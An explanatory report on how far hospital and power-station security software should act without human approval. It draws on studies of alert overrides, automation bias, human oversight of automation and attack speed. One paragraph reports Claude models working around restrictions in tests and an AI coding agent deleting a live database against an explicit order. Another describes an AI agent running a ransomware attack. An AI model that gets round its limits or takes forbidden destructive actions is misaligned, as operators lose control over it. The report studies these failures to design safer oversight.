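A vendor's "medium autonomy" label could describe software that waits for approval or software that acts without it. A hospital learns more by asking what the product may do to a particular machine. Ghanem assigns levels to individual actions for this reason. Software may rank alerts at level 4, but it may isolate a live machine at level 3 only if automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. Otherwise, isolation drops to level 2 and needs approval.

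Finner and colleagues built a demonstration program for steering a vehicle that interrupts people less abruptly. It has a main display and a simpler backup, and the security software periodically restarts each one from a clean copy to remove any malware hiding in memory. Before the main display restarts, a countdown can appear with buttons to restart now or postpone, and the program switches to the backup. The user can't postpone restarts forever.

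The ward could copy the order of these steps. Before isolating the central workstation, the software would start a spare display, confirm that it receives all 24 heart rhythms, and only then begin the countdown. The nurse may be away from the screen, so the hospital would have to decide what the software does if the countdown ends without a response. Waiting is probably safer if the spare display isn't working.

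Finner and colleagues also let a person suppress a security response altogether, for example to keep an important radar running even though an attacker has probably compromised it. They compare this to an antelope whose immune system slows down while it runs from a lion. The boiler operator may need the same option for a few minutes, as long as the console readings still match the gauges in the plant.

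### Off switches and outside limits

Hospitals already apply some of these ideas to AI in general. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health in Indiana and other health technology leaders now design an AI tool's off switch before launching the tool. According to *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?* in Becker's Hospital Review, Parkview also sorts AI tools by risk, while WakeMed in North Carolina starts with small trials among interested clinicians. A similar trial of security software could start with a few office computers.

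Hospital leaders quoted in the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describe autonomy as "a dial, not a switch". For example, the health system WellSpan has an AI assistant that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month, and staff review every interaction before WellSpan gives it more autonomy. A hospital's security software should isolate far fewer machines than that, so it is realistic to require staff to review every isolation before the software is given more autonomy.

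Staff also need a fallback for when they turn an automated system off. Jesse Ehrenfeld, quoted by the American Medical Association, said that a doctor needs to know how to turn off an algorithm that controls a patient's ventilator in the operating room. Someone then has to set the ventilator by hand. Turning off security software leaves the medical equipment running but makes an attack easier, so the SOC must watch the network more closely until the software is back on. Parkview has prepared for a larger failure with a separate, read-only copy of patient records that clinicians can use when the main system or network is down, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records*.

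Limits written only into an AI model's instructions aren't enough. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models working around restrictions, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Ghanem describes a 2025 case in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit order not to change anything. The vendor responded by separating test systems from live data, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

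Security software needs similar barriers. Its account at the power station should not have permission to lock operators' accounts, and the network equipment on the ward should reject any command from the software to cut off the heart signals. The software also shouldn't be able to change those permissions or its own envelope. Ghanem would allow only a named person who is accountable for the results to change an envelope, and would record each widening under their name. This would guard against the gradual drift that Bode and Watts found in air defence.

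Engineers can test these barriers by using the software's own account to try to lock a test operator's account during a quiet shift, then checking that the sign-in server refuses. They should repeat the test after every update to the software or the server, since either could restore a removed permission.

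## How well do people use alerts and overrides?

A limit on automated action works only if somebody steps in when the software makes a mistake. No published trial seems to have tested how well clinicians or plant operators do this when the mistake is an automated security action. The closest evidence comes from decades of research on warnings, blocks and overrides in software that checks doctors' prescriptions.

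### A block that was hard to override

Patients who take warfarin, a blood thinner, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010) reports a trial of a strong measure to prevent this combination at two Philadelphia teaching hospitals. The trial randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a "nearly hard stop" or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. According to Penn Medicine, the nearly hard stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

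The desired response to an alert was not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it. But after six months the university's ethics board ended the trial because four patients in the blocked group had received treatment late. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, and none were harmed. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

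We can compare the benefit with the cost:

- Orders changed because of the block: (0.572 − 0.135) × 194 ≈ 85
- Changed orders per delayed treatment: 85 ÷ 4 ≈ 21

The trial measured changed orders and not bleeding, so it can't show whether one delay for every 21 changed orders was a good exchange.

Security actions could cause worse delays, because these clinicians had advantages that the nurse on the cardiac ward lacks. They knew their patients, they could see why the system had refused the order, and they had an official way to get it approved. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was one of the very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter, so the block was also unusually well founded. Most security alerts are false, so a security block that was equally hard to override would hold up far more legitimate work for each attack it stopped.

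A weaker version had no measurable effect. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two warnings about combining warfarin with common painkillers such as ibuprofen. One warning required a response and the other didn't. Clinicians gave the desired response to 25% of the warnings that required a response (114 of 464) and 28% of those that didn't (154 of 560). The trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction. The two trials also involved different drugs, so comparing them doesn't cleanly test how much inconvenience matters. Still, a hospital shouldn't expect much from an "Are you sure?" box on a security override.

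### What does a high override rate mean?

Overriding an alert can be the right decision, though managers often read a high override rate as a sign of careless staff. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts. Clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study. Doctors and pharmacists checked many of these overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines, and judged 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate.

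These ranges are so wide because the alerts differ so much. In Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatient prescribing, one of the 23, clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney-related alerts at almost the same rate (77.4% and 78.0%), but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. The override rates alone would not have shown that the allergy alerts needed fixing, while the kidney alerts were mostly right and clinicians were ignoring them.

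Only five of the 23 studies looked at whether drugs harmed patients, but all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides.

Ignoring an alert is sometimes the right response. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewers examined 382 alerts and found 28 of them (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure for all alerts is probably higher. The 7.3% is close to the 9% of security alerts that were real in the earlier calculation, and the study gives an idea of how people behave when a warning is nearly always wrong.

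Overrides of clinical alerts are only partly comparable to security overrides. A doctor who overrides an allergy alert often knows something that settles whether the drug is safe, such as that the patient has taken it before without trouble. "Patients have tolerated before" was among the most common reasons in Poly and colleagues' review. A nurse who overrides the isolation of a workstation also has good reasons, but they concern the patients and don't show whether the workstation is infected. Reviewers of security overrides would therefore have to judge both whether the override was right for the patients and whether it was safe for the network.

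### Accepting wrong advice

People also make the opposite mistake of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Dratsch and colleagues measured this tendency, called automation bias, in 27 radiologists reading mammograms. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

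| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got most of the misleading cases wrong. The set-up was artificial, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

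Training people in AI's weaknesses doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

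This trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone. *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that included this baseline. It asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound had softened from moisture. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy significantly below the baseline, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The review also reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check. This is a problem for security alerts, because a nurse who reads "this workstation is compromised" has nothing to check, whereas a radiologist can look at the mammogram again.

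Not every study finds that clinicians defer to AI. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes research on diagnosing skin disease in which incorrect AI misled people without medical training but not primary care doctors. Field evidence is also less worrying than laboratory evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a live randomised trial in which doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had interviewed the patient first, so doctors didn't seem to be copying its conclusions. But the trial included no planted errors, and doctors who mostly receive good advice may never reveal how they treat bad advice.

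The skin study suggests that expertise in the subject being judged protects people. If so, ward nurses and boiler operators, though expert in their own work, are like the study's untrained participants when they have to judge network traffic.

### How do security analysts treat an AI's verdicts?

There is one good trial of security analysts, who are experts in the threat. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested one of the company's products on 167 professional analysts. The analysts sorted emails that employees had reported as phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving up passwords or opening malware. One group worked without AI. A second saw the AI's verdict and a short reason for it. A third got the emails in the AI's order, most suspicious first, without knowing that AI was involved.

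The AI had made no mistakes on the test emails, so Bono planted false labels. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails included one malicious email that the AI appeared to have labeled harmless and one harmless email that it appeared to have labeled malicious.

| AI's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict and agreed | Analysts without AI who gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
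| "Harmless", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", wrong | 46% | 17% |

When the AI wrongly labeled a real attack harmless, the share of analysts who missed it nearly tripled. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails that the AI labels harmless, since they will mostly agree with it. The product already closes those emails automatically. The conclusion is reasonable, but somebody still has to find the attacks among the closed emails, for instance by giving analysts a random sample without the AI's verdicts.

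The third row matters more for security actions, because a wrong "malicious" verdict would isolate the cardiac ward's workstation. Bono takes the small difference in that row as evidence that analysts weren't rubber-stamping. But each analyst saw only one such email, so the comparison is between roughly 30 of 56 analysts and 25 of 52. The AI's true effect could be anywhere from about 13 percentage points fewer acceptances to 25 points more.

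The level is also worrying, whatever the difference. About half the analysts in both groups called a harmless email malicious. The scoring encouraged this, because participants earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one. If p is the chance that an email is malicious, calling it malicious earns more on average when:

4 × p > 1 × (1 − p), or p > 0.2

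Analysts who saw the verdicts also knew that about 80% of the "malicious" ones were correct, so a sensible participant would have accepted such a verdict unless the email looked clearly harmless. Bono chose the points to reflect that missing an attack usually does much more harm than a false alarm. That holds for email, but a hospital that rewards its analysts the same way for isolation decisions should expect them to approve many wrong isolations. The blame analysts face for missed attacks also makes them more likely to approve.

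There is less evidence from working security operations centers (SOCs). Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, placed two doctoral students as analysts in a university's SOC for about 14 months. They built an AI agent that gathered evidence and drafted reports but couldn't change anything on the network. In the last four months, experienced analysts who chose to use it reused its output in more than 90% of cases. The study had no planted errors or control group, so this rate could mean that the output was good or that analysts had stopped checking it. Banstola and colleagues did find that analysts relied on the agent most when its evidence was easy to verify.

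Less experienced people seem to manage worse on hard problems. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a small study of master's students. Those with a chatbot did better at routine tasks, such as spotting phishing, but sometimes followed its wrong suggestions about complex attacks. Over-reliance was also a central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study with 25 SOC staff. Most valued language models for jobs such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks.

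In none of these studies could an analyst's decision disconnect anything. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that help run networks, found no study dedicated to how people work with these agents over long periods. A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares human review with automatic containment, but the human reviewers are also simulated.

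### Why are the hardest cases left to the least practised?

Even a careful overseer may lose the ability to take over. The classic argument comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mostly about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. Those parts are usually the hardest, and automation has removed the routine work that used to give people practice.

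Bainbridge distinguishes several things that an operator loses:

- Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level, but one who has only been watching may overcorrect and make it swing back and forth.
- Knowledge of how the plant behaves becomes harder to recall if the operator rarely needs it. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because people learn this by acting and seeing what happens.
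- The operator no longer carries an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.

Watching the automation isn't a realistic job either. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than an operator, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen.

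Bainbridge's paper is an argument, not an experiment, but it fits the power station closely. Suppose the software has handled every suspicious login there for three years. If it then locks the wrong account, the shift supervisor must remember a release procedure they may never have used, while the boiler's water level is falling. Controlling the boiler is less of a problem, because the operator was already at the controls when the account was locked and knows the boiler's state. A colleague called in from elsewhere would have to work that out first. The argument also applies to the remote analyst, who will get only the unusual alerts and will no longer have practice from investigating ordinary ones.

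Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They argue that long use of these systems weakens the attention and skill people need to oversee them. People who must approve one step after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from programmers and writers, who rarely have to make decisions within minutes.

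### Does more automation make recovery worse?

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested part of Bainbridge's argument in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment had compared two or more degrees of automation, in tasks such as process control and air traffic control. Because the experiments measured performance in different ways, Onnasch and colleagues turned the results into rankings and compared them using Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside:

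Tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

If performance improves with every increase in automation, tau is 1. If it worsens with every increase, tau is −1.

When the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance, with an average tau of 0.51. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, more automation was associated with worse performance, with an average tau of −0.34 across the nine experiments that measured this. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased.

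The damage seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this step, tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. In security, this is the step from software that scores an alert to software that chooses to isolate the machine. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of what is happening, so they recommend leaving people some part in those choices if recovery matters.

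The −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it averages only two results. The other four of the six experiments didn't measure recovery. Most of the 18 experiments also used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) put expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and reported no such trade-off in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not predict what happens in a control room. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the simulator study hadn't properly tested the effect, but conceded that their own meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings.

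The simulator is the more relevant setting for a plant. It is harder to say which setting is more relevant for a SOC, because sorting alerts on a screen is more like the laboratory tasks. Skill loss seems likely where software makes nearly all the decisions and people rarely practise, but its size in a hospital or power station is unknown.

### Can a rule requiring oversight do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. Green also argues that the policies, which rest on the assumption that oversight works, make it acceptable to adopt algorithms that would otherwise look too faulty or controversial to use. Agencies and vendors can then blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. This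 resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here the policy meant to protect people creates it.

Suppose a hospital is considering security software that wrongly proposes isolating ward workstations several times a week. Nobody would let the software act alone, but requiring an analyst to approve every isolation could easily make the purchase look responsible, even though Bono's trial suggests that the analyst might approve about half of the wrong proposals.

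As a remedy, Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve that case. Public approval is a better fit for a welfare agency than for a hospital's security settings, because attackers would also read them. The evidence requirement works well for hospitals, which can test their oversight in drills that include false alarms.

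Mitchell and colleagues reply, in effect, that oversight fails largely because nobody designs for it. They agree that official frameworks contain little about whether overseers can realistically do the job. But they would keep human overseers and take their needs as seriously as the AI's abilities, with deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotation to protect attention, and work that preserves skill. If they are right, Green's evidence shows that badly supported oversight fails, and better support could change the result.

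The experiments offer some support to both sides. Clinicians in the skin study resisted wrong advice, so human review can be a real check. But the physicians in Pakistan remained vulnerable to wrong advice after a 20-hour course, so support has to involve more than telling people to be careful. Green's objection is strongest where reviewers see only what the software displays, and weaker where they can get independent information, as an analyst does by calling the ward.

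### Which design measures have evidence behind them?

The best-supported measure is to show people fewer alerts. In Bono's trial, analysts using the AI found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and about 83% of that gain came from no longer reviewing emails the AI classified as harmless. Hospitals can also fix or remove alerts that staff are right to ignore. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder about patients' home medicines that appeared too early, when doctors opened the form before pharmacists had finished their part.

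Offering people an alternative probably also helps. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, alerts warned that a patient's genes made a painkiller unsuitable and offered to order a suitable one instead. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%, which is below the range that Poly and colleagues found. The study had no comparison group and the alerts were unusually specific, so the offer of a substitute may not explain the low override rate. On the ward, the equivalent is the spare display that starts before the software isolates the main one.

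Showing people the AI's reasons has mixed results. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. They were 65% accurate when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% with written reasons, 78% when they saw what would have changed the verdict, and 82% with confidence and reasons together. However, novices tended to accept written reasons uncritically. The study was small and had no group working without AI, and Rajhans works for a security vendor.

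Medical studies are less encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when researchers gave them systematically biased AI predictions, and that adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, which was not a significant improvement. In the skin study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August (Digital Health Insights, 2026), doctors did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. People without medical training trusted the explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing.

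These findings may be consistent, because a fluent paragraph makes a verdict more persuasive without making it easier to check. Banstola and colleagues' agent presented its evidence in the form analysts would have collected by hand, including screenshots of each lookup, so an analyst could check a claim quickly. A security alert should therefore show the 40 connections and the maintenance calendar before any prose about them.

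A warning about the particular case can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases, again with errors planted in three. Half saw how accurate the chatbot had been on standard tests, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, with a range of 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings were averages from three other AI models, so the light could be wrongly green when those models made the same mistake as the chatbot.

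The case for practice is mostly theoretical. Bainbridge recommends a short period of manual control in each shift or, where that is impossible, time on a simulator. Training should teach general strategies, because nobody can rehearse an unknown fault. Bainbridge also says that people may need the most training on the most reliable systems, since those give them the least experience. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis let people experience an automation failure during training, although earlier research had found that doing so affects how people use the automation. That is another reason to include false alarms in a hospital's drills.

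Feedback requires better records than most override logs provide. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends logging acceptance, modification, rejection, override and emergency bypass separately. Someone then has to judge which decisions were right. The medication studies suggest that this is feasible, since their reviewers' agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. For security actions, a nurse and an analyst could review each month's cases together, including the isolations that nobody questioned, and tell the people involved what they found.

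## When should automation decide, and when should it only assist?

In Bono's trial, about half of the analysts who saw an AI's wrong warning accepted it, so a human reviewer won't always prevent a mistaken isolation. Whether a hospital or plant should let the software act without a reviewer depends mostly on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on whether the reviewer has information that the software lacks.

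### Why let software act?

People who favour automatic response usually argue that attacks spread faster than anyone can review alerts, that security teams receive more alerts than they can read, and that delay lets an attacker do more damage. If all this is true, software that waits for approval will usually act too late.

Checking 3,000 alerts a day would occupy about thirty analysts, which is a good reason to let software sort them and close the harmless ones. It is a weaker reason to let software isolate a ward's workstation, because few alerts concern such machines. If responding to six of the 3,000 would cut off equipment that patients depend on, and an analyst spends ten minutes on each, the work takes an hour a day. Fein, the Darktrace executive, wrote in Dark Reading that nobody can approve every action, but he still wants people to set the limits and handle the most essential requests.

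The harm from delay also varies. Ransomware raises deaths among patients already in the hospital by about a third, so stopping it early is very important. But waiting ten minutes for an analyst does harm only if the attack progresses in that time.

### How fast do attacks move?

Three security firms published figures in 2026 from attacks they handled in 2025. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's entry to their move to another machine. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 incidents and measures the time from entry to data theft. Its headline figure of 72 minutes is for the fastest quarter of intrusions, as SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (2026) explains. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports on investigations by Mandiant, the firm Colonial Pipeline consulted, now owned by Google.

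| Interval | Attacks in 2025 | Earlier attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to another machine, criminal groups | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | About 48 minutes on average in 2024 | CrowdStrike |
| Entry to data theft, fastest quarter | 72 minutes | 285 minutes in 2024 | Palo Alto Networks |
| One group's entry to its hand-off to another group | 22 seconds (median) | More than 8 hours in 2022 | Kutscher |
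| Entry to discovery | 14 days (median) | 11 days in 2024 | Kutscher |

The 22 seconds are the time between a break-in by criminals who specialise in gaining access and the hand-off of that access to a ransomware gang, not the time ransomware takes to spread through a network. The hand-off is so fast because these criminals increasingly install the gang's tools during the break-in. A minor malware alert may therefore be the only warning before a serious attack, and Kutscher advises security teams to treat such alerts as urgent.

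When an intruder goes unnoticed for 14 days, a ten-minute approval step adds little to the delay. In nearly half of Mandiant's cases, the organisation didn't find the first evidence itself. Palo Alto Networks often found that the evidence was already in the logs, but staff had to piece it together from several disconnected systems during the attack. Both findings support automating the analysis of alerts, which doesn't take any system or decision away from a nurse or an operator.

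All three firms sell incident response services, and they mostly see attacks that got past the victim's defences. Their figures also cover every industry, so attacks on hospital wards or control rooms may be faster or slower. Palo Alto Networks found that wrong settings or gaps in security coverage materially helped the attacker in more than 90% of its cases. Fixing these problems would prevent some attacks without locking anyone out.

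An analyst who answers within ten minutes could therefore often stop a criminal from reaching the next machine, but not in the fastest cases. The alert may also come some time after the criminal gets in, which leaves the analyst less than the full 29 minutes. At 02:40 a hospital may have nobody who can answer that quickly.

#### Attacks run by AI

AI could make the fast cases more common. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026) describes an attack in late June in which an AI agent stole credentials, moved between systems, encrypted data and delivered the ransom note. The agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of code. Sysdig, the security firm that investigated the attack and named the attacker JadePuffer, reported that the agent once went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds.

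A person still chose the victim and set up the servers, and had probably obtained an important password in an earlier break-in. The agent got in through a software flaw catalogued in 2025, so an update might have kept it out. Kutscher wrote that most breaches in 2025 came from human and organisational failures rather than directly from AI. The JadePuffer attack came later, and Sysdig's Michael Clark expects more like it because it was so cheap to run.

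For the cardiac ward, an attacking AI agent's persistence may matter more than its speed. If the security software blocks 40 suspicious connections from a workstation and then waits an hour for an analyst, an agent on that workstation could try hundreds of other routes. The software therefore has to keep blocking new connections without waiting for the analyst. Even then, the agent could attack the few systems that the workstation needs, such as the server that receives the heart signals.

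### What can a person add?

The case for human decisions can't rest on AI being weak at medicine. Microsoft has reported that its diagnostic system did much better than physicians on very hard simulated cases. A system like this may well contain more knowledge about dangerous heart rhythms than the ward nurse has.

But security software can't infer from general medical knowledge that eight patients have no bedside alarm. Microsoft's system could ask questions and order tests to learn about the patient. The ward's playbook receives network traffic and a score, and has no step for asking questions. The nurse's advantage is knowing who is in which bed, what the workstation is doing for them, and whether the portable monitors in the cupboard work.

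This argument weakens if the hospital gives the software a live list of patients and their alarms, which would let it judge the danger faster than an analyst who has to telephone the ward. Some facts will still reach the list late or never, such as a monitor failure an hour ago. Likewise, a link to the boiler's water level at the power station would explain the operator's odd commands, but it would not show a repair that somebody has agreed over the radio.

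Three other arguments for human decisions are common, and they prove less on their own:

- **Irreversible harm.** A person can't undo brain damage from an unnoticed cardiac arrest any better than software can, and a delayed response may also let an attacker do permanent damage. A person helps mainly by preparing, for instance by attaching portable monitors before the workstation goes offline.
- **Accountability.** Somebody has to answer for each action, but they don't have to approve it at the time. The operators who set narrow limits for a block on burner commands can answer for what it does.
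- **Skill.** Analysts who never decide anything will probably lose the ability to take over. Drills can provide the practice, though, and it would be hard to justify leaving a real attack running so that an analyst can stay in practice.

In SecurityWeek's *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, Steve Durbin, chief executive of the Information Security Forum, argues that errors can compound in a fully autonomous system because it uses its own output as the input for its next decision. He adds that few organisations can guarantee that their data is sound to begin with. Suppose software wrongly isolates a hospital server. Dozens of computers that have lost the server start searching the network for it, which looks like a spreading attack, so the software isolates them too. A person who knew about the first isolation could recognise the pattern and intervene. A cap on the number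 of machines that the software may isolate in ten minutes could also stop the cascade, even if nobody had recognised the pattern.

### Weighing the two mistakes

A simple rule can combine these considerations. Suppose the software can either isolate a machine at once or wait for a person to review the alert. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, H the extra harm that a real attack does during the wait, and C the harm of a false isolation. Acting at once is better on average when:

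pH > (1 − p)C

Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which the software should act:

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If the attack is real, the ward loses its display whether automation isolates the workstation immediately or a reviewer does so a few minutes later, so that loss doesn't favor either option.

H depends on how long the review takes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attack does 500 units of harm if it spreads, and that it has a 10% chance of spreading during a ten-minute wait:

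H = 500 × 0.10 = 50

Suppose also that a false isolation does 1 unit of harm for an office laptop and 200 for the ward workstation, or 20 if staff can quickly restore the heart signals on the ward. The table shows how likely a real attack must be before the software should act by itself. Its figures for the other two waits are based on an assumed 2% chance of spreading in two minutes and 80% in three hours.

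| Wait for review | H | Office laptop (C = 1) | Ward workstation (C = 200) | Ward workstation with fast restoration (C = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes | 10 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Ten minutes | 50 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Three hours | 400 | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

These numbers don't come from a real hospital, but they show why a single threshold, such as the playbook's score of 90, can't be right for both machines. With a ten-minute wait, the software should isolate the laptop even at a 3% chance that the alert is real, but leave the ward workstation connected even at 75%. If 9% of alerts are real, as in the earlier calculation, an ordinary alert justifies isolating the laptop but not the workstation.

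The bottom row implies, uncomfortably, that a hospital with no analyst at night has a stronger case for automatic isolation than one with a good night shift, because its alternative to a hasty automated decision is a very late human one. Such a hospital could instead pay for faster review or portable monitors, either of which would protect patients better than lowering the threshold for automatic isolation.

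The software's score is also not a probability, so to use the rule, the hospital has to estimate p from the share of past alerts with similar scores that were real attacks. For a ward workstation, there may be too few such alerts for a reliable estimate, and then p is largely a guess.

#### What if staff can prepare during the wait?

The loss of the display cancels out only if the wait does nothing for the patients. Suppose the nurse and a colleague can attach portable monitors in those ten minutes. Waiting then avoids nearly all the harm of isolation, even when the attack is real, and acting at once is better only when:

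pH > C, or p > C ÷ H

With fast restoration, the threshold rises from 0.29 to 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40. Without fast restoration, C is 200 and H is 50, so even a certain attack wouldn't justify isolating the workstation before the monitors are in place.

#### What if a smaller action would do?

Isolation and waiting are rarely the only choices. Suppose that blocking only the workstation's 40 new connections does 2 units of harm when the alert is false, because a technician has to reschedule the maintenance. Suppose that it also prevents 80% of the 50 units of harm when the attack is real:

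Threshold for the block = 2 ÷ (2 + 40) ≈ 0.05

At a 9% chance of a real attack, the software should block the connections at once. Once they are blocked, isolation could prevent only the remaining 10 units of harm during the wait, so its threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.95. A quick, narrow action by software therefore gives people more time to decide whether to take the damaging one.

The harm of a false alarm can also change from hour to hour. On a quiet night at the power station, with a colleague signed in under a separate account, wrongly locking the operator's account might do only 5 units of harm. With C at 5 and H still at 50, the threshold is 0.09. If the pump has failed and the water is falling, C might be 500 and the threshold 0.91. The failed pump also explains the strange commands, so an attacker is less likely to be behind them. A fixed rule for locking accounts would not adjust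 for the change in harm or the change in likelihood.

### When does a reviewer only add delay?

The rule assumes that the reviewer decides correctly. Suppose 50 of 100 alerts about the ward workstation are real, a review takes ten minutes, and the illustrative harms are the same as before. The chance of a real attack is 0.50, below the threshold of 0.80, so the software should wait for the reviewer.

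| Who decides | Harm from waiting | Harm from false isolations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, at once | 0 | 50 × 200 = 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A reviewer who makes no mistakes | 50 × 50 = 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| A reviewer who approves 54% of the false isolations | 2,500 | 27 × 200 = 5,400 | 7,900 |
| A reviewer who approves everything | 2,500 | 50 × 200 = 10,000 | 12,500 |

A reviewer who approves everything is worse than no reviewer, because the ward still has the same false isolations and real attacks have ten more minutes to spread.

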